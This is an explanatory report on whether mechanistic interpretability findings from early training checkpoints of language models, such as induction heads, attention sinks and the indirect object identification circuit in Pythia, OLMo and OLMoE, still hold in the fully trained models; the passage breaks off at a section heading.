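# Do interpretability findings on partially trained models hold for fully trained ones?

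## What partial training is, and what it means for a finding to carry over

Developers train a language model by feeding it text in batches of a few million words. After each batch, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions of the text improve slightly. Each adjustment is called a step, and a full run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the resulting network for the mechanisms that produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with work that only observes a model's outputs.

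Most interpretability findings concern the final checkpoint of a training run. Some researchers study earlier checkpoints, either to see how a mechanism forms or because a shorter run is cheaper. Suppose one of them finds the few parts of a half-trained model that let it complete a repeated phrase, and wants to rely on that finding in the finished model, perhaps to monitor those parts or switch them off. The weights kept changing for a few hundred thousand steps after the measurement. The same parts may still complete the phrase, other parts may now do it in the same way, or the model may use a different method.

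Waiting until the training run ends does not remove the difficulty. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that companies often keep training models they have already deployed. When they do, a study of the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of a pretraining run, is also a study of a partially trained model.

### The parts of a transformer

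Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list starts the token's residual stream, a running total that later parts of the network add their results to.

The network then works through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to the tokens so far, takes in information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. A head "attends to" a word if it gives that word a large weight. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. Pythia 1B, which comes up often below, has 16 layers of 8 heads, or 128 heads. In this report, a component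 is one attention head, one MLP block or one neuron.

After the last layer, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a logit difference of 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as probable as the other. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 1.39 if its probability was 1/4 and 0.69 if it was 1/2. Because the loss is averaged over the whole text, one skill can change a good deal while the loss hardly changes.

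### How researchers arrive at a finding

The probe, the oldest of the common methods, is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes for a given input. Barez and colleagues recount that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019, with researchers testing whether a layer's activations held information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, which is why Tigges and colleagues prefer causal tests.

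In ablation, the simplest causal test, researchers replace a component's contribution with zero or an average and see what gets worse. Removing almost any component does some damage, so the result needs a comparison. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) sets a group of heads to zero and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

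Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from a different input. For example, a competent model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. Changing the second *John* to *Mary* makes *John* the right answer. A researcher runs the model on the original sentence, but replaces one head's output with its output from the altered sentence, and measures the logit difference between the two names. If the difference shrinks sharply, that head carried information that the answer depended on.

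A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. The algorithm is the sequence of steps that the circuit carries out, described without naming the components. Tigges and colleagues find circuits at many checkpoints using a fast approximation to patching, which estimates, for each connection, how much the output would worsen if that connection carried values from an altered input. They then look for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside the set gets altered values. Xu uses a method that requires less computation, comparing each head's attention to the position that the task requires with its attention to other positions. Xu includes a head in the induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns, if the ratio exceeds 50.

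Both procedures use a cut-off that researchers choose. A component that falls just below the cut-off at one checkpoint and just above it at the next will appear to be new, even if the network barely changed. Some of the changes that studies of training report are of this kind, so a careful study repeats the count at several cut-offs.

### Earlier checkpoints and short-run copies

A partially trained model is either an earlier checkpoint from the run that produced the finished model or a short-run copy. A short-run copy is a separate model trained from scratch on far less data than the model it stands in for.

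Training produces the final checkpoint by repeatedly adjusting the weights of earlier ones. For example, head 4 of layer 4 occupies the same position in the weight arrays at step 3,000 and step 143,000, and its later weights are the earlier ones plus 140,000 updates. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) relies on this continuity when it tracks individual neurons by their coordinates across the checkpoints of a model family.

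*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the idea of continuity. Suppose that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each weight update, has length at most *G*, and that a change of size *d* in the weights changes the activations by at most *Ld*. With learning rate η, one step moves the weights by at most η*G* and the activations by at most *L*η*G*, so a learning rate below ε/(*LG*) keeps the change in activations under ε. Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in real training. A larger limitation is that the bound covers only a single step. Over *T* steps the activations could drift by up to *T*ε, and *T* may be 143,000 or more than a million. Continuity therefore lets a researcher trace a component through training, but it doesn't guarantee that the component keeps its function.

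A short-run copy has no such link to the finished model. Its own random seed determines its starting weights and the order of its data. The numbering of heads is also arbitrary, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, does not change what the network computes. "Layer 4, head 4" in the copy therefore does not correspond to any particular head in the full model, and a researcher has to match heads by what they do. Xu notes that the heads that implemented a given skill varied across six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model.

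The other difference is the learning-rate schedule. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical schedule, in which the learning rate rises for 5,000 steps and then falls linearly to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint 2% of the way through training still has a learning rate of about 99% of the peak. A copy trained with the whole schedule fitted into that 2% of the data finishes at 10% of the peak. The two models are the same size and have seen the same amount of text, but the checkpoint is still being updated in much larger steps. Late decay also has its own effects on a model's internals, which are covered in the section on the last stages of training.

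Researchers use briefly trained copies of a model because full pretraining takes so much compute. One pretraining run for *OLMoE* took about ten days on 256 high-end processors (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024). At the same speed, training on 2% of the data would take about five hours. How well such copies represent the full model has to be tested, and the PolyPythias runs, which repeat the training of small models with new seeds, provide some of the evidence.

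### The public model suites

Outsiders can follow a mechanism through training only if the developer saved and published checkpoints. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of models built for this purpose, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. The models trained on each version were trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so the full run covers just under 300 billion.

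The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has since released longer runs. Its first OLMo models, from early 2024, were trained on at least 2 trillion tokens. AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists 3.05 trillion for the later 1-billion-parameter model, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. OLMoE was trained on 5.13 trillion, with a checkpoint every 5,000 steps. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with 64 small MLPs in each layer and a learned router that picks 8 of them for each token. It has 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active at a time.

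Studies often give the timing of an event as a share of training, and the same share comes to very different amounts of text in these runs:

| Model | Tokens in the whole run | Tokens per step | 2% of training | Nearest saved step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (any size) | 300 billion | 2.1 million | 6 billion | 3,000 |
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 3.05 trillion | 2.1 million | 61 billion | 29,000 |
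| OLMoE | 5.13 trillion | 4.2 million | 103 billion | 25,000 |

Pythia's final checkpoint has seen about as much text as OLMoE had after 6% of its training. By token count, then, a "fully trained" Pythia model is comparable to an early OLMoE checkpoint, and a mechanism that settles by the end of Pythia's run might have kept changing if training had continued. A claim about timing is much more useful with both the share of training completed and the token count.

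The suites also differ in how early in training their public checkpoints begin. Pythia's start with the untrained network, while the earliest Xu could find were at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE.

Comparisons between the suites also don't isolate one cause. Xu treats OLMo 1B and OLMoE as two architectures trained on the same data, a web collection called DCLM. DCLM text makes up most of OLMoE's mix, according to Muennighoff and colleagues, but AI2's model card lists a different collection, Dolma 1.7, for OLMo 1B. A difference between the two models could therefore come from the data as easily as from the architecture.

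This kind of study is impossible for most other models. The strongest are closed, so outsiders cannot inspect even the final weights, and many of the rest are released with little besides their weights. Muennighoff and colleagues reviewed the main mixture-of-experts releases of the time, including Grok, Mixtral and DeepSeek's models, and found that most came without training data, code or logs. Biderman and colleagues counted the checkpoints available for every member of earlier model families and found one for GPT-2, which leaves nothing to compare, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo. *Amuro and Char* (2024), a study of how pretraining relates to later fine-tuning, includes an appeal to developers to publish more checkpoints.

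The choice of models has slowly widened since. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses OLMo-2, OLMo-3, two models from the LLM360 project, and Pythia, because it required dense checkpoints and fairly large models. The largest model it studies has 13 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a release with models of up to 32 billion parameters and all their intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining had three stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material, then long documents.

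When a model is trained in stages, it is unclear which point counts as fully trained. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses OLMo-2 checkpoints only up to the end of stage 1. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) follows OLMo 3 through all three stages. The model that users interact with comes later than either endpoint, after post-training such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

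### Five levels at which a finding can carry over

"Does the finding still hold?" has several possible answers at once, depending on what the finding was about.

At the least demanding level, behaviour, a finding carries over if the finished model can still do what the early one did. A finding can also fail at this level because the early model lacks the skill. OLMoE's score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, starts to rise in the multiple-choice format only at around 1 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the way through training, so at 2% the multiple-choice mechanism did not exist yet. Circuit-finding software will return a circuit even when the model lacks the skill, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful.

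The algorithm is the next thing that can carry over. In the sentence about John and Mary, the model might detect which name occurs twice, steer attention away from it, and copy the other. Two checkpoints can perform those steps using different heads. Tigges and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happens in Pythia, and a section below covers their evidence.

A finding can also carry over at the level of individual components. A researcher who wants to switch off three particular heads in the finished model needs the finding to hold at this level, because other heads may now carry out the same algorithm. Replacement of some of a circuit's components by others is called turnover. For a short-run copy, survival at this level is undefined until someone has matched the two models' heads by function.

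Features are directions in a model's activations that represent something recognizable in the input, such as a topic or a particular word. Researchers usually find them with sparse autoencoders. A feature's direction can change during training while its meaning stays the same. Xu, Huang and colleagues found that directions in a Pythia model kept drifting after the features' meanings had formed. A detector built from the early direction could miss the feature in the final model, even though the model still represents it.

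The last level is measured quantities, such as an accuracy, a count of heads or a threshold. One quantity can carry over even when another from the same experiment doesn't. Xu measured how high a head's attention ratio can climb by chance, using random target positions at five checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The 99th percentile stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, while the maximum varied between 7 and 767. A threshold based on the 99th percentile at one checkpoint is therefore usable at the others, unlike one based on the maximum.

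The five do not form a hierarchy in which survival at one guarantees survival at those below. For example, a circuit could keep all its heads while two of them exchange roles, and a score could stay the same while the algorithm behind it changes.

### Counting what two circuits share

Studies that compare circuits by their components mostly report either recall or Jaccard overlap. Recall is the share of the final circuit's components that were already in the earlier checkpoint's circuit. Jaccard overlap is the number of components that the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

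Suppose the early circuit consists of heads A and B, and the final circuit consists of heads A and C. Recall is 1/2, because one of the final circuit's two heads was already in the early circuit. Jaccard overlap is 1/3, because the circuits share one of the three heads that appear in either. A paper could correctly report either that half of the final circuit was in place almost from the start or that the two circuits share only a third of their heads, and these descriptions would leave readers with quite different impressions.

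Part of the gap between recall and Jaccard overlap follows from their definitions. When the two circuits have the same size and recall is *r*, Jaccard overlap is *r*/(2 − *r*), which is lower than recall unless the circuits match exactly or share nothing. A recall of 2/3 becomes an overlap of 1/2, and a recall of 0.9 becomes 0.82. The rest of the gap comes from heads that were in the early circuit and later left it, which recall ignores. An "early circuit" made up of all 128 heads of Pythia 1B would have perfect recall for any final circuit but would be uninformative. For that model's induction heads at about 6 billion tokens, Xu reports a recall of 2/3 and a Jaccard overlap of 1/3.

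A recall that looks low can still be far above chance. Two heads drawn at random from 128 would recover 1/64 of a final circuit on average, so a recall of 1/2 is strong evidence of continuity, though it is a poor reason to assume that any particular head will stay in the circuit.

Overlap also depends on which checkpoints are compared. If a circuit's heads change during training from {A, B, C} to {B, C, D}, then {C, D, E}, then {D, E, F}, each version has a Jaccard overlap of 1/2 with the one before it, but the first and last share no heads. Tigges and colleagues compute overlap both with earlier checkpoints, smoothed over time, and with the final circuit. Only the comparison with the final circuit bears directly on whether an early finding can substitute for a late one.

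Both measures also count every head equally. If removing A lowers the model's accuracy by 40 points and removing B or C lowers it by 2, replacing B with C hardly matters. If removing A lowers it by 2 points and removing B or C lowers it by 40, the same replacement changes most of the working circuit. Distinguishing these cases requires ablating the heads at both checkpoints.

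## Induction heads: early formation, later replacement

Xu studied induction heads, the attention heads that complete repeated patterns, by ablating heads early and late in training. If B followed A earlier in a text and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes *sat* more likely.

### How an induction head works

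Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two attention heads in different layers that together complete the pattern A B … A. An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key at every token so far, and gives the largest weights to the tokens whose keys best match the query. The two heads complete the pattern in three steps:

1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it, which is A, and adds information about A to B's residual stream.
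2. At the second A, the induction head computes a query that matches tokens preceded by A. B's key now contains that information, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B into the residual stream at the second A, which raises B's logit as the next token.

This works for any tokens A and B, so the two heads can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens that the model has never seen. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. A standard one-layer model cannot have such a head, because the head needs keys that an earlier layer has modified.

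Ablations confirm that induction heads depend on previous-token heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) gave Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 2,000 sequences of random tokens that contained the token pair A B and ended in A. The models ranked B as the most likely next token in only 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80% of the sequences. Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads cut these figures to 0%, 0% and 0.3%.

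### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues trained 34 transformers and saved snapshots during training. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. For the large models, the rise came 1–2% of the way through training.

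Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also showed a small bump, the only stretch of training in which its decline sped up rather than slowed. Predictions changed as induction heads would change them. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

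To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key. With this change, an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise gained little from long contexts, now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also removed induction heads directly from small models without MLPs. This eliminated almost all in-context learning at every point from the start of the bump to the end of training.

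The evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each large one, so two events could easily appear simultaneous. Other mechanisms that combine heads across layers might also have formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large ones.

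They also thought the case was stronger for the time of the bump than for the end of training. The model's predictions at token 50 keep improving, so new mechanisms may be needed just to keep the gap at 0.4. Barez and colleagues point out a limit on the opposite inference, from the final model back to training. Ablating an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint, but not whether its formation caused the ability to develop.

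### When the heads form in a cheaper copy

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size *B* (sequences per step) and the context length *C* (tokens per sequence). They found that induction heads start to form after about

*N* = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38 tokens.

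Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

If a researcher trains a short-run copy with an eighth of the full model's batch size, then by this formula the copy's induction heads appear after 27% as many tokens but about twice as many steps. The researcher therefore has to convert any timing measured in the copy before applying it to the full model. Changing only the seed affects the timing much less. Aoyama and colleagues got similar timings from three seeds, and in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), previous-token heads emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every seed of Pythia 14M.

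### Which heads stay in the circuit

Xu tracked induction heads to the end of training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, using ten checkpoints per model (the study's limitations section lists eight for OLMoE). At each checkpoint, Xu screened all the heads again on the 256-token random sequences. A head's selectivity is the attention ratio described earlier, with B as the position the task requires. A head with no preference for B scores 1, and a head at the cut-off of 50 gives B about a sixth of its attention.

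(The formula in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* has a uniform share of attention as the denominator. That would cap the score at about 255, and Xu reports scores in the thousands for previous-token heads, so the denominator must in practice be the attention that the head gave elsewhere.)

Much of the final circuit appeared very early in training. The screen found two of Pythia's final three heads after 2% of training and two of OLMo's final three after 0.3%. For OLMoE, Xu reports two-thirds of the final circuit after 0.8%, which must be approximate because the circuit has four heads.

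Xu then compared the final circuit with the formation circuit, meaning the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any head did. The head counts at formation in this table follow from Xu's overlaps and other counts:

| Model | Formation, in tokens | Heads at formation | Heads at the end | Heads in both | Jaccard overlap | All final heads present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 80 billion (27% of training) |
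| OLMo 1B | 2–10 billion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 3,048 billion (100%) |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.29 | 1,677 billion (33%) |

These circuits are so small that adding or removing one head changes the percentages a lot. But the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the cut-off from 30 to 100, so the turnover isn't an artefact of setting it at 50.

Some of the formation dates are imprecise. Xu sampled no Pythia checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate measurement in the same study found a head with a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia's first induction head therefore formed within the first 0.7% of training. Xu's figures for OLMo conflict. In the text, Xu dates formation to about 10 billion tokens, and the overlap implies one head at that point, but according to the recall figures, there was one head at 2 billion tokens and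 two at 10 billion.

Pythia and OLMo both have an overlap of 0.33, but their sets of heads changed in different ways. Pythia lost three of its five early heads and gained one. One of the lost heads, layer 5 head 7 (L5H7), had a selectivity of 164 at formation, close to the 172 of L4H4, which is still the strongest induction head at the end. OLMo lost none, and its overlap is low because it gained heads. The last one it gained, L12H8, only just qualifies, with a selectivity of 56. Removing OLMo's other two heads reduces its accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%, or one sequence in 2,000, and removing L12H8 as well makes no further difference. So the heads that the skill depends on in OLMo were in place at 10 billion tokens.

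OLMoE shows the largest reversal. At 20 billion tokens, its two most selective induction heads were L7H15 and L6H1, with scores of 165 and 156. Anyone studying that checkpoint would have treated them as the main heads in the circuit. By the end of training, their scores had fallen to 3 and 1, while L9H8, which had scored 25 and failed the screen at 20 billion tokens, had risen to 165.

Xu studied one training run of each model, so which heads stop passing the screen probably depends on the run. Turnover also doesn't occur in every stretch of training. In a 124-million-parameter model that had finished training on one dataset, the same five heads passed the screen before and after 8,000 further steps on another. That continuation was short, and both datasets were English web text.

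An early circuit can determine where later ones form. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes models that first learned an induction circuit in a brief preliminary training stage. During the main training, induction heads formed in the places that this circuit had fixed. The preliminary stage improved the model's predictions only temporarily. After 10 million words, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 45% lower than in a model without that stage, but after 300 million words it was only 1% lower.

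### What the departed heads do afterwards

A head can stop attending to B and still contribute to the model's ability to predict B. Xu therefore zeroed groups of heads at formation and at the final checkpoint, and measured the change in accuracy on the random sequences:

| Heads removed | At formation | At the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three heads that left the circuit | −10.2 points | +0.3 |
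| OLMoE: three heads that left the circuit | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE: L6H1 alone (left the circuit) | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L10H2 alone (left the circuit) | not reported | −0.3 |

The final models get only 4–5% of the sequences right, so a loss of 4 percentage points removes most of their accuracy. Pythia's three replaced heads mattered a lot when they formed but not at all in the final model. OLMoE's replaced heads still mattered as a group.

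Xu explains the difference by what each head became. The three Pythia heads and OLMoE's L10H2 became attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the input. L7H15 and L6H1 became duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its own earlier occurrence. At the second A, such a head attends to the first A, one place before B. OLMoE's L3H15 supports this explanation. It was a duplicate-token head throughout and never showed the induction pattern, yet removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with an average of about half a point for random heads in the same layer.

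The ablations show that OLMoE's duplicate-token heads contribute to induction, but not how. In the basic mechanism that Olsson and colleagues describe, no head has to find the earlier A. They also mention a variant in GPT-2 in which one head finds the earlier A and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. This variant needs position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 adds but Llama-style models such as OLMoE do not.

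OLMoE is also the only one of the three models in which departing heads took on this role. The comparison with random heads is noisy when accuracy is so low. When Xu checked a larger group of heads in Pythia, removing random heads left accuracy anywhere between 0.65% and 28%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. The turnover study uses four to eight random draws per comparison, which helps but is still few.

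An early finding about L6H1 would be only partly useful in the final model. Switching the head off would still impair induction, but a monitor that checked for its attention to B would detect nothing.

### Attention sinks appear late and stay

A head's attention weights normally must add up to 1, so the head has to attend somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token absorbs this surplus attention while contributing very little to the head's output. When they removed the requirement that the weights add up to 1, the share of sinks in a 1-billion-parameter model dropped from 45% to 2.5%, and its loss hardly changed. This fits Xu's finding that induction heads that turned into sinks no longer affected induction.

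Sinks follow a different course from induction heads. In Xu's three models, no head that had become a sink ever stopped being one, at any cut-off. None formed in the lowest two layers. Most of them also arrived long after the induction circuit:

| Model | Early share of heads that are sinks | Middle of the run | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 10.9% at 6 billion tokens | 46.1% at 80 billion | 57.8% |
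| OLMo 1B | 0% at 52 billion, 7.4% at 117 billion | 70.3% at 264 billion | 80.9% |
| OLMoE | 3.5% at 20 billion | 50.8% at 419 billion | 75.8% |

Between 117 and 264 billion tokens, the number of sinks among OLMo's 256 heads rose from 19 to 180. Xu calls this a sharp transition between adjacent published checkpoints, but AI2 saved OLMo every 1,000 steps, so there are dozens of unexamined checkpoints in between, and the change may have been gradual. A researcher who stopped OLMo at 61 billion tokens, 2% of its run, would have seen few sinks or none in a model that ends up with 207.

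This also affects how heads can be classified. Labeling each head by its strongest attention pattern is simple and works while sinks are rare. Once sinks make up most of the heads, many heads that also do induction get labeled "sink", and Xu had to screen for induction separately to find them.

The timing of attention sinks in one model doesn't reliably predict their timing in another. In a 60-million-parameter model, Gu and colleagues saw sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after only 1 to 2 billion tokens. When they kept the number of steps fixed but cut the distinct training text from 5 billion tokens towards 50 million, the sinks disappeared. A smaller learning rate delayed and weakened them. A copy trained for a short run could therefore lack sinks for several reasons unrelated to the full model.

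Architecture can also keep attention sinks weak. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), models built like Pythia 410M developed strong first-token attention in their middle and late layers during training. It stayed much lower throughout training in versions with a gate on the output of each attention layer.

The pattern seems fairly durable after pretraining. Gu and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions and found almost the same share of sinks in Llama 3 8B (99.0% and 98.9%), but a drop from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral 7B.

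### Induction heads that turn into function-vector heads

Xu's screen covers six fixed attention patterns, so it can't detect a head that takes on a more abstract function. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studies one such kind of head, called function-vector heads. When a model is given ten examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new country, these heads produce an output that represents the task itself.

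To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output on that prompt with the average. The head's function-vector score is how much this replacement raises the model's output for the correct answer.

Across seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of the run. Many function-vector heads started with induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads, but these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

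Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why these heads' induction scores fall. Induction may be a stepping stone, which a head abandons once it has learned the more effective method. Or the heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is now spread over several uses. The first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does serious damage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heads matter because they do both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

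Yin and Steinhardt's ablations also revise what Olsson and colleagues proposed. In 12 fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples in the prompt. But heads that score high as induction heads also tend to score high as function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

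Part of the disagreement comes from how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and by that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning can therefore be roughly right for one measure and wrong for another in the same model.

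It could also be right at one checkpoint and wrong at a later one. Accuracy on the example-based tasks started to rise when the induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in fully trained models, so it's still unknown whether induction heads caused that first rise. In some toy tasks, in-context learning itself fades as training continues, which a later section covers.

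The way a model is trained can make its early heads more likely to last. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models that start shallow and gain depth during training by duplicating blocks of layers. Most strong induction heads in a finished model descended from heads that were already strong induction heads in the early, shallow stages. Because layers are duplicated, one early head can have several descendants in different layers. Removing the top induction heads also hurt these models more than it hurt a model trained at full depth from the start, on both kinds of measure, though function-vector heads remained important.

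### Is an early checkpoint enough to find the circuit?

Xu concludes from the early recall that "for circuit-discovery purposes, you do not need the final model." But calculating recall requires knowing the final circuit. A researcher who has Pythia only at 6 billion tokens would find five heads, two of which will stay in the circuit, and couldn't tell from the list which two.

Choosing the strongest heads would not have solved this, because in OLMoE the two strongest were among those that later stopped being induction heads. Xu also tracked how many independent directions a head's output varies in across inputs. This number rose before the induction pattern did in all ten final heads, and in L4H4 it was already high at 0.5 billion tokens. But it also rose in the heads that later lost the pattern, and fell only as they lost it, so it can't be used to predict which heads will lose the pattern.

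A list of heads made early in training is also incomplete. At 20 billion tokens, the screen would have missed the heads that joined OLMoE's circuit late, and removing those heads eliminates 4.3 of the final model's 4.8 points of accuracy. The screen also misses duplicate-token heads such as L3H15, but it does so at every checkpoint, including the last, because it measures only attention to B.

Xu's claim holds up better for the algorithm than for particular heads. Within the first 2% of training, all three models had heads that match and copy, and they still had such heads at the end. A researcher can therefore learn from an early checkpoint whether a model completes patterns by matching and copying, and roughly how many heads are involved. Anyone who wants to switch off or monitor particular heads should repeat the screening on the final model. This takes a single pass over 2,000 short sequences,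 so relying on the early list saves almost nothing once the final model exists.

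## Predicting the right name: a stable algorithm with a misleading early stage

To continue a repeated pattern, a model only has to find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. Choosing between two names takes more steps. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model could copy either name, but the right one is *Mary*, which occurs only once. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of *gave*. The circuit that performs it is among the most closely studied in any language model, so researchers can check in some detail whether a model uses the same steps at different checkpoints.

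### How the circuit chooses a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out the circuit in the finished GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 144 attention heads. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The team traced the computation backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head passes on to chosen later parts of the network. They arrived at 26 heads, most of which carry out three steps:

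1. At the second *John*, duplicate-token heads attend to the first *John*, and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both kinds add information about the first *John*'s position to the residual stream.
2. At the last word, *to*, S-inhibition heads attend to the second *John* and collect this information. They pass it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to *John*. (The S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
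3. Name-mover heads, also at *to*, attend mostly to *Mary* and copy that name to the output.

To check that name-movers copy names, Wang and colleagues fed the internal representations of names through each head's output weights. For all three name-movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test shows what a head does with a name it attends to, but not which name it attends to.

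The description also led to a successful prediction. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating *Mary* as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that mentioned John again did not increase errors.

Two heads in GPT-2 lower the logit of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model would have such heads. After "All's fair in love and", early layers predict *love* again because it has just occurred. A copy-suppression head attends back to *love* and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for *war*. In the sentence about John and Mary, GPT-2's name-movers have already promoted *Mary*, so these heads lower *Mary*'s logit, though not enough to change the answer.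 Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help in Pythia. Both names already have high logits when the signal reaches these heads, and the heads lower the logit of the name that occurs more often.

Even in GPT-2, some of the computation for this task happens outside the known circuit. The circuit's 26 heads alone reach 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found groups that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is almost as large as the full model's original logit difference.

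### The heads change and the algorithm stays

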